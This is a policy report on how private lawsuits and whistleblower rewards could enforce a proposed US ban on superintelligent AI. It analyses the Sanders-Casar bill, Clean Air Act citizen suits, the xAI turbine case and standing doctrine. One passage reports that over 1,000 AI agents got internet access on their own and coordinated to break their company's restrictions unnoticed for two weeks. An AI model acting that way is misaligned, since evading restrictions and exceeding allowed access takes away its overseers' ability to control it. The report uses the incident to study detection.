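# Citizen suits and whistleblower rewards as ways to enforce a ban on dangerous AI development

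## Why a ban on AI development might need private enforcers

Private enforcement lets people outside the government help enforce a public law. The United States uses it in several fields. Environmental groups sue factories that discharge more pollution than their permits allow. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, lets an employee who knows of a fraud sue in the government's name and keep part of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case.

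In 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed to ban building superintelligent AI, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Neither country has passed such a law. If Congress did, someone would have to notice violations and act on them, and private people might do part of both jobs. In this report, a *ban statute* means a hypothetical federal act that forbids anyone to develop superintelligent AI and requires a licence for advanced training.

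### What a ban would forbid

Most of what a ban would police happens during a training run. An AI model is a very large file of numbers. To train one, a developer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months, so the offence is large, expensive and visible to many workers while it lasts. Enforcement is harder once training ends, because the finished file fits on a few hard drives and anyone with access can copy it and carry it out of the building.

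The nearest real counterpart to a ban statute is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that are able to destroy or disempower humanity, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

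If that account of the wording is exact, the change matters. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A ban on AI that matches people could have covered such a model at once, but if the ban applies only to AI that beats people in most domains, the developer has plenty of room to argue that its model isn't covered.

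Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, and fewer newer chips would be needed. A training run can therefore reach the threshold without filling one of the giant, closely watched data centres.

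The bill also covers less advanced systems if they have any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes the first trait as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The piece objects that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw products already in use. That looks like a correct reading of the quoted words. The wording also affects enforcement. An engineer can tell whether a run will pass 10^25 operations, but honest colleagues will disagree about whether a half-trained model "greatly" accelerates research, and people who are unsure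 that they have seen a crime are less likely to report one.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would run the system. It would monitor the most advanced models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public release. According to Stan, no firm could make or market advanced AI until the department granted it a charter.

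Individuals who violate the ban face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, reckless violations count as well as intentional ones. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Ganglani (2026), in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, takes this to mean judicial dissolution, in which a court orders the business to close.

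Neither the summary nor the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions lawsuits by private people, rewards for informants or protection for whistleblowers. The full text has since been published as S. 5493. Roll Call describes a bill carried out entirely by the new department, with no role for private plaintiffs or paid informants. Short summaries and news reports skip minor clauses, so these omissions are weak evidence about the text itself. They are better evidence about the sponsors' priorities, since the sponsors did not present private enforcement as part of the plan.

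The bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), though Casar has since floated a "skinny" bill aimed only at AI that improves itself. The British counterpart, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, is even less likely to pass because it is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It would create criminal offences with large fines or imprisonment and require monitoring of precursor systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

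A milder American approach relies on auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. Large developers would have to publish transparency reports and submit to independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of a longer draft that set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation and would have had a federal centre license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a trade group, objected that the audits would endanger trade secrets.

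Private auditors would catch things that a small agency misses, but they mostly examine what developers declare, so they are unlikely to find a training run that a developer hides.

### Not knowing and not acting

An agency can fail to enforce a ban because it does not know of a violation, or it can know and do nothing. A tool that fixes one of these problems may be useless against the other.

The obvious danger with a *secret training run*, meaning the training of a banned or unlicensed model that its developer hides from the regulator, is that the regulator won't find out. According to the sponsors' press release, in July 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got access to the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If a company can miss that on its own machines, a department across the country could miss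 much more. But some of the staff in a secret training run know about it because they are carrying it out, whereas OpenAI's staff did not know what the agents were doing.

That is why *insiders* matter. These are employees, contractors, suppliers or evaluators who learn of a violation through their work. Some would sympathise with a ban. Fortune names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the current employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. But a company would probably not pick people who make such endorsements for a secret project, so the number of endorsers is a poor guide to how many insiders would report a violation.

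Speaking out has also put employees' money at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law gave him little help, since ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of law, and the risks that worried him and his colleagues were not illegal. A statute making dangerous AI training a crime would close that gap by itself, because reporting the training would mean reporting a crime.

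An agency may also fail to act for more ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff or a fear of losing in court. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would start at once and end only when the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules, so the main enforcer would still be hiring while the ban was in force. Presumably the Justice Department could prosecute in the meantime, but without the specialists the bill is meant to supply.

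Politics could do the same on a larger scale. In the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A president who holds that view might one day run the department that enforces a ban passed by an earlier Congress. Courts would offer little help on their own. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless Congress has given them standards to apply.

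Sometimes an agency is right not to act. It may doubt the evidence, or it may be watching one site in order to find another, in which case a private lawsuit would warn the target. Letting private people sue when the agency has chosen not to means accepting that some will sue in cases like these.

### Four tools

A *citizen suit* addresses inaction by letting private people sue a violator, or an agency that neglects a duty, and ask a court to order compliance. Any penalty usually goes to the Treasury, so the plaintiff's motive is the result and perhaps the recovery of legal costs. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury to get into federal court and must also have found out about the violation, which may be the harder requirement when a developer conceals a training run.

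*Whistleblower rewards* help an agency learn about violations it may not know about. An insider who gives the agency *original information*, which is information from the person's own knowledge or analysis that the agency did not already have, receives a payment if the case succeeds. But the agency decides whether to bring a case, so if it does not want to act, the tip leads to no enforcement and the insider receives no reward.

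A *qui tam suit* could, in principle, address both failures. A private person, called the *relator*, sues in the government's name and gives the government the evidence. Officials may take over the case. If they decline, the relator can generally continue alone and collect a larger share of any money recovered.

*Anti-retaliation protection* gives workers a legal claim against an employer that punishes them for reporting. The case is about the retaliation, and the AI model is only background. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill from May 2025, follows the usual procedure. A worker would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The protection addresses ignorance by making it less risky to speak up,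 but it gives nobody a way to stop a training run.

| Tool | Failure it addresses | Who acts | Who gets the money | Who controls the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen suit | Agency does not act | A private person or group with an injury | Treasury; the plaintiff may recover legal costs | The plaintiff |
| Qui tam suit | Both | The relator | Treasury and relator share it | The government if it joins, otherwise the relator |
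| Whistleblower reward | Agency does not know | A person with original information | Treasury or a special fund; the agency pays the whistleblower | The agency |
| Anti-retaliation protection | Agency does not know (indirectly) | The worker whom the employer punished | The worker | The worker, often after a complaint to the Labor Department |

As the money column shows, relators are paid a share of what the government recovers, and agencies commonly fund rewards from the fines they collect. The penalties in the sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill are prison and dissolution, neither of which raises money for these payments. A legislator who wanted to add either tool to a similar bill would first have to add fines or find the money elsewhere.

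### An invented case

Suppose a company secretly trains a banned model for three months in a rented data centre. Two hundred people know that something is happening, and 30 of them know what it is. These figures are invented to illustrate how citizen suits and whistleblower rewards might work.

The 170 people in the outer group might be technicians who replace failed chips, the landlord's site staff, accountants who pay the rent and suppliers who deliver the cooling equipment. They see a large job, heavy electricity use and unusual secrecy, but a lawful, cautious customer could look the same. The 30 in the inner group are the researchers and engineers who run the training, along with a few executives. Any of them could hand over the model's design and the logs of the run. But they could also go to prison under the statute, and many of them probably own shares in a company that a court could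 dissolve.

One of the 170 could send a vague tip about a large unexplained workload, and the agency would have to decide whether that justified an inspection. One of the 30 could tell the agency enough to settle the matter in an afternoon. A campaign group eager to bring a citizen suit would not be among either set of people and would have heard nothing.

A whistleblower also has to report early. If a training run takes three months, a report in the second week gives the agency more than two months to enter the building before the model is finished. By the end of the third month, the company has the model's weights, and a court order to stop training would come too late.

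## Citizen suits: the environmental model and what an AI version would contain

A citizen suit depends on a *private right of action*, which lets a private person, and not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. Congress wrote the first modern citizen-suit provision into the Clean Air Act in 1970, as section 304, and put a close copy into the Clean Water Act two years later, as section 505. Regulators had too little money to pursue every polluter, some cases were politically awkward, and sometimes the government was the polluter (Phillis, 2026, *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*). Anyone drafting a citizen-suit clause for a ban statute would probably start from these two sections, because courts have spent half a century interpreting them.

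### How a suit proceeds

Any person, including a company or an association, can sue under section 304 of the Clean Air Act. The Clean Water Act limits the right to those with "an interest which is or may be adversely affected". The difference matters less than it seems because federal courts require a concrete injury whatever the statute allows.

The usual defendant is a violator, such as a factory that emits more than the law allows. According to PolicyRisk's *Citizen Suits*, plaintiffs can also sue anyone who builds, or plans to build, a major new source of pollution without the required permit. This is the closest existing match for unlicensed AI training. The plaintiff has to prove that the project needed a permit and had none, but doesn't have to wait until the plant emits anything.

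The other possible defendant is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), if it neglects a duty that the Act makes mandatory. A plaintiff can enforce only what an agency "shall" do, not what it "may" do. This distinction would matter for the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy "shall" publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, but "may" issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The bill has no citizen-suit clause. If someone added one modelled on section 304, a plaintiff could force the Secretary to publish an overdue report but not to inspect a suspicious building.

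Before suing over an emission limit, the plaintiff must notify the EPA, the state and the violator, then wait 60 days. The delay gives the violator time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. The 60-day rule applies specifically to suits over emission standards and limits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The Act sets no waiting period for a suit over a missing construction permit.

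The government can block a citizen suit over emission limits by suing first, if it is "diligently prosecuting" the violator. In 1992 an environmental group notified Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina, that it would sue over mercury in the company's wastewater. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue the company instead, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ran out. A federal judge later held that the state had not prosecuted diligently, and let the group's suit go ahead. An AI developer with close ties to the licensing agency could try to block a citizen suit in the same way.

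Under the Clean Air Act, only a civil case by the government blocks a citizen suit. Under the Clean Water Act, a criminal case does too, according to the statutory text on govinfo. The Clean Air Act's rule would suit an AI ban better because an indictment doesn't by itself stop a training run, and prosecutors may take months to prepare a trial.

If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the violator to comply, impose penalties, or both. The penalties go to the Treasury, except that a judge in a Clean Air Act case can direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment. The plaintiff gets no damages, but courts can order the defendant to pay for a successful plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses, which is how small groups can afford to sue large companies.

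### Violations that stop before the suit starts

A secret training run might last only three months. A 60-day notice period would use up two of those months, and under a rule like the Clean Water Act's, the suit could then fail because the violation is over.

The Supreme Court set that limit in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, repeatedly violated its water permit between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sent their notice in February 1984 and sued in June. By then the company had upgraded its treatment system, and its last reported violation was in May.

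The Court held that section 505 does not allow suits over wholly past violations. It relied partly on the present tense of the phrase "alleged to be in violation". It also reasoned that a notice period would be pointless if the violator could not avoid the suit by complying. A plaintiff must therefore allege in good faith that the violation is continuous or intermittent, and so likely to continue or recur.

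Congress loosened the rule for air pollution in 1990. Section 304 now also covers anyone alleged "to have violated" a standard, if there is evidence that the violation was repeated, according to the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits*. That wording fits one long training run badly, because a plaintiff could argue that each day of training was a new violation, and the developer would answer that the whole run was a single act.

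Suppose a campaign group learns of a 90-day training run on day 35 and sends its notice the same day. With a 60-day notice period, it cannot sue until day 95, five days after the run ends. The notice would also have alerted the developer to a leak and given it two months to copy the model and delete the logs. A factory can solve the problem by stopping its pollution during the notice period, but a developer still has the model after training ends.

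A legislator could fix part of this by making it an offence to possess the model, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. The violation would then continue for as long as the developer kept the model, and *Gwaltney* would not bar a suit. But the suit would still come after the most useful time to act.

### Proof from the polluter's own reports

Water cases are common partly because they are easy to prove. A factory or sewage works with a discharge permit has to test its own wastewater and send the regulator signed results, which the public can read. A volunteer can compare the figure for mercury with the limit in the permit and count the violations. Good intentions are no defence, and the polluter can't easily dispute numbers that its own manager signed. Phillis reports that the campaign group Tennessee Riverkeeper has brought 31 Clean Water Act suits since 2010. That pace would be hard to keep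 up if the group had to sample every pipe itself.

An AI ban would have no such evidence unless Congress created it. The data-centre moratorium bill would create some. Under it, the Energy Department would publish each site's energy use, water use, noise levels and "financial vehicles" every quarter. Outsiders could use the electricity figures to estimate a site's computing capacity.

But chips can draw about as much power answering customers' questions as training a banned model. A modest training run may also not stand out, because a cluster of H100 chips just big enough to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days needs only roughly 5 megawatts, including cooling and networking. The bill's bright-line definition covers sites above 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment. For smaller sites, someone has to establish that the site develops or runs AI models "at scale".

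A public register of computing would be closer to the water reports. Anyone with more than a set number of advanced chips would report how many they had, how many operations each large job used, and which licence covered the job. An executive would sign the report under penalty of perjury. Companies that rent out chips would file separate reports, so that outsiders could compare the companies' figures with their customers'.

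Developers would reasonably object that a register exposes trade secrets, because rivals could use it to work out the scale and timing of each other's projects. Congress could address this by delaying publication, but a long enough delay would hide a training run until it was finished.

A developer with a secret training run would presumably file a false report or no report at all. The register could still help if the landlord reported honestly and its figures didn't match the developer's. Federal courts dismiss complaints that offer only suspicion, so a plaintiff needs specific facts before a judge will order a company to hand over its internal records. A mismatch between signed reports might be specific enough, and so might a document from an insider.

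### The turbines behind Colossus 2

One citizen suit already involves AI infrastructure, although it concerns air pollution. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued on behalf of members who live nearby. One member, a nurse, lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

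The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and filed suit 60 days later, on 14 April. It asks the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtains permits and installs pollution controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $11 million for a violation lasting 90 days. A developer that expected its model to earn billions might pay that much and continue, so the order to stop matters more than the penalties.

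xAI had an answer ready. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year, as reported by Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed, though it had brought no enforcement action of its own. It argued that its right to join any citizen suit included a right to end it, and that judges should not review its reasons. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's commentary *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* describes the argument as novel.

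The U.S. Department of Justice argued that cutting the turbines' power would endanger military operations that depend on the AI model Grok. It submitted a defence official's statement that the model had helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. In July the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the request (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

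On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the government end the suit. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen suit by itself, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. She did let the government join the case. Within days, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the suit after all (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

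On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her. xAI had argued that citizen suits unlawfully hand the president's powers to private people. Brown answered that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, and so "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted by Stan). The suit can now proceed, but Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that her decision did not settle whether xAI violated the Act.

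A higher court may disagree with her about the president's powers. In August, Phillis counted four pending federal cases that challenge citizen suits on similar grounds. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Phillis that he once would have put the chance of success near zero but now finds it "not implausible". The challengers object most to private suits that seek fines for the Treasury. An AI provision that sought only court orders would give them less to attack, so a careful drafter would ensure that the right to seek an order survives if the courts strike down the right to seek penalties.

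Even if Brown's reasoning holds, a suit like this may be too slow to stop a training run. The NAACP asked for an emergency order on 6 May, and the court scheduled the hearing for 24 August. That is more than six months after the original notice, long enough for two 90-day training runs. The plant grew in the meantime, and Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers counted 59 unpermitted turbines.

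Appeals can take far longer. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil* describes a Clean Air Act suit that environmental groups filed more than ten years ago. The case reached the full regional federal appeals court on the question of whether the groups could sue.

The turbines were also much easier to find than a secret training run would be. Neighbours could hear them, and a thermal drone filmed them running, as Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* shows. But nobody could work out from the noise or heat what model the chips were training.

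### Unwilling agencies and opportunistic lawyers

The xAI case is still a good argument for letting private parties sue. The state had exempted the turbines and the federal government wanted the data centre running, so without the NAACP probably nobody would have asked a judge whether the exemption was legal. A government that uses a developer's models in war might be just as reluctant to enforce a ban against that developer. Beyond the xAI case, the Trump administration has cut back its own policing of air and water pollution while attacking citizen suits, according to E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*.

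It is harder to say whether citizen suits add to public enforcement in ordinary times or displace it. A notice can push a regulator to act. In 2025 an environmental group gave notice of a suit over plastic pollution near Seadrift, Texas, and the state opened an investigation and sued the manufacturer itself, according to Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*. But a regulator might also inspect less where it expects activists to look for violations, and Earthjustice is a law firm listing its own successes, so its account can't show how often that happens. Displacement seems a smaller worry for secret training runs, because outsiders would have so little evidence that no sensible agency would leave the searching to them.

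Another objection is that lawyers who can make money from enforcement go after technical violations that hurt nobody, and that companies settle because fighting would cost more. Goldberg and Hansen make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 white paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. They want states to let only officials enforce AI regulations. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies.

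Their most striking example is an Illinois law that lets people claim $1,000 or more when a company collects their fingerprints or other biometric data without proper disclosure. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show harm. Illinois had nine such cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 in the next. The hamburger chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion over fingerprint scans of 9,500 employees. One study that Goldberg and Hansen cite put the average payout at $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for lawyers.

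Little of this applies to citizen suits. Plaintiffs in Illinois keep the money, so more violations mean a bigger payout for them and their lawyers. In a citizen suit, the penalties go to the Treasury, and the lawyers can recover only reasonable fees.

Goldberg and Hansen argue more persuasively that it can take an investigation to establish whether an AI developer broke the rules, and that officials usually investigate before they sue, while private lawyers often sue first. Suing first is a serious problem under a rule as vague as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill about systems that "greatly" accelerate AI research. A rival developer could sue over it to slow a competitor down or to get at its internal documents. A licence rule leaves less room for such suits, because the plaintiff has to prove only that a training run passed a numerical threshold and that nobody had licensed it.

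The white paper's preferred alternative is to let companies correct violations before anyone punishes them. California's attorney general tried this under the state's privacy law and brought companies into compliance in 75 per cent of the cases where the office sent notices. A company can correct a privacy policy by rewriting it, but deleting a banned model may not correct the violation, because the company can keep another copy.

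Legislators have so far preferred to have officials enforce AI laws. California and New York both require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and both leave enforcement to state officials. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the AI law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026). Goldberg and Hansen note with approval that the first change Vermont legislators made to one AI bill was to remove its private right of action.

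The federal proposals to halt AI development follow the same pattern. Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill relies on the Energy Secretary, and the later superintelligence ban relies on its new department. The moratorium bill also sets no fine for violations, so even a plaintiff with the right to sue would have no penalty to ask for.

### Drafting an AI version

Much of section 304 could go into a ban statute almost unchanged, but the parts written for slow, visible violations would have to change. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

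| Clause | Clean Air Act, section 304 | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Any person with a concrete injury | The same |
| Suits against violators | Breach of emission limits; building without a permit | Training above the threshold without a licence; possessing the resulting model |
| Suits against the agency | Neglect of a mandatory duty | The same, with a duty to inspect within 10 days of a credible report |
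| Notice | 60 days for emission limits, with a copy to the violator | Five days, to the agency only |
| Effect of a government case | A diligent civil case blocks a suit over emission limits | Blocks the suit only if the government has asked a court to stop the training |
| Past violations | Only if repeated | Any violation in the past five years |
| Court orders | Comply with the Act | Stop training, preserve the logs and surrender every copy of the model |
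| Penalties | A daily maximum, paid to the Treasury | A multiple of what the training cost, paid to the Treasury |
| Legal fees | The court may award them | The same, including against plaintiffs who sue in bad faith |

If notice is secret, the plaintiff would also have to file the suit under seal, meaning that the court keeps it confidential at first. Otherwise the developer would learn of the case from the public docket. The False Claims Act already requires this for suits in the government's name. A short sealed period would also let the agency tell the judge that it is watching the site and needs more time, which would reduce the risk that a private suit will spoil an investigation.

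The xAI dispute suggests that Congress should also specify whether the government can end a citizen suit. Suits would be useless against an unwilling agency if the government could end them at will, but a plaintiff might force the disclosure of classified work if the government could never end them. A compromise would let the government ask for dismissal but require it to convince the judge, in private if necessary, that the suit would damage a real investigation or reveal a specific secret. A president's general preference for faster AI development would not be enough. The Justice Department would probably argue that even this requirement intrudes on the president's powers.

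The clause on emergency orders may be the hardest to get right. A plaintiff who wants a judge to stop something before trial normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely, and the judge then weighs that harm against the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because the need for realistic training exercises outweighed the possible harm to whales. A developer with military customers would rely on that case. A statute could direct judges to treat unlicensed training above the threshold as irreparable harm, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove in a few days of hearings how dangerous an unfinished model is.

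Even then, federal rules would require the plaintiff to post security to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Judges often ask environmental groups for only a token sum, but they don't have to, and an AI developer could lose a lot of money while thousands of chips sit idle. Without a cap on the security, a campaign group could persuade the judge and still be unable to afford the order.

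## Who could show an injury in federal court

A campaign group that could afford the security for an emergency order would still need *standing*, the right to bring a particular case in federal court. To have standing, citizen-suit plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, among other things. Congress can't waive the standing requirement, because the Supreme Court derives it from Article III of the US Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". A judge who finds no standing must dismiss the case, even if the defendant clearly broke the law.

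A factory's neighbours can usually point to harm it has done them. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent a harm that hasn't happened and would fall on everybody at once. Federal courts are wary of suits over future harms and of suits over harms that everybody shares.

### Crocodiles, rivers and late reports

The standard test for injury comes from the US Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Interior Department before doing anything that might threaten a protected species. The department decided that this duty did not cover projects abroad, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, hoping to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and said they meant to go back, but neither could say when.

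The Court ruled against the group because it had not met all of these requirements:

- **Injury:** the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is real and personal to the plaintiff.
- **Causation:** the harm comes from what the defendant did, and not from the independent choices of someone outside the case.
- **Redress:** a ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy the harm.

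An intention to return "some day" was too vague to make the injury imminent. The Act's citizen-suit clause let "any person" sue, but the Court held that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal right to sue. It added that standing is especially hard to show when the plaintiff objects to how the government treats someone else. Anyone who sued an agency for failing to inspect a developer would be in that position.

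River users did show an injury in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the case about the South Carolina incinerator. Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. Members of the environmental groups lived between a quarter of a mile and 20 miles from the plant, and said they had given up fishing, swimming or picnicking along the river because they feared the discharges. The trial judge had found no risk to health and no damage to the environment. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs only had to show injury to themselves, and that giving up use of a river out of reasonable fear is an injury. It also held that penalties would help to remedy that injury, even though the Treasury gets the money, because they discourage the polluter from further violations.

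People who fear a training run can't easily copy the river users' argument against Laidlaw. The company was certainly discharging mercury, and they had stopped using the river because of it. Lying awake worrying about superintelligence is not a comparable loss.

The deterrence argument also fails if the violation ended before the suit began. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file reports about its hazardous chemicals, then filed them all after a citizen group sent notice of a suit. The Court ordered the case dismissed because the group already had the reports, and fines paid to the Treasury would not compensate it for getting them late.

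Congress was free to change *Gwaltney*'s rule about past violations because that case interpreted the Clean Water Act, but it can't override *Steel Co.* by statute because that case interpreted the Constitution. A clause allowing suits over any violation in the past five years, like the one suggested for an AI version of section 304, would therefore help only plaintiffs who still suffer from the old violation or face another one.

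### Future risks, technical breaches and distress

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that allows the government to intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government probably wanted to monitor. The Court ruled by five votes to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It listed five things that would have to happen before the government used this law to intercept one of the plaintiffs' conversations, including officials choosing this law over their other powers and a special court approving.

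Some of the plaintiffs had flown overseas to talk in person, but the cost didn't count as an injury because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The same reasoning would defeat a suit by someone who built a bunker in case a developer lost control of its model. Other rulings accept a "substantial risk" in place of a certain injury, but the Court has never said how large that risk has to be.

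In two cases about personal data, the plaintiffs could show little beyond a broken statute. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a website had wrongly described a man as wealthy, married and the holder of a graduate degree. The Court held that breaking a statute is not by itself an injury. A wrong postcode, for instance, would rarely hurt anyone.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied that rule to 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had labelled as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The 1,853 people whose labels the bureau had sent to businesses could sue. The other 6,332 could not get damages for the risk that a business might see their labels. But the Court said an imminent and substantial risk can support a suit to prevent a harm, so a request to stop a training run has a better chance than a claim for damages.

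In his opinion in that case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh described a hypothetical factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land. He wrote that even if Congress passed a law allowing anyone in the country to sue, the neighbour could sue in federal court but someone in Hawaii could not. In a superintelligence case, a plaintiff in Hawaii would argue that she is in as much danger as the developer's neighbours.

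Distress does not count as an injury either. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a unanimous Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone by doctors who neither prescribed nor used it. Campaign groups in the case argued that they had standing because they had spent money opposing the drug, but the Court held that such spending does not give an organisation standing.

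The US Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) may have tightened the test further. The National Trust had won an order against the construction of a White House ballroom. To show an injury, it relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who visits the neighbourhood about once a month and said the new building would spoil the view. On 31 August five justices suspended the order. They said that offence and distaste are not injuries, that expertise makes no difference, and that the plaintiffs in *Laidlaw* had lost more than a view. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that someone could now have standing for wanting to look at a crocodile but not for wanting to look at the White House.

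The order is provisional, since the Court decided only that the government is likely to win on standing. In *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf writes that the majority may be cutting back the environmental cases by requiring people who can no longer enjoy seeing something to show that they have also lost some other use of it. He thinks judges invented the whole doctrine and Congress should be free to override it. The Court has been moving the other way. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in *Laidlaw*, and the law professor Richard Lazarus told Fortune (2026) that the Court is more like Scalia's now than it was in his lifetime.

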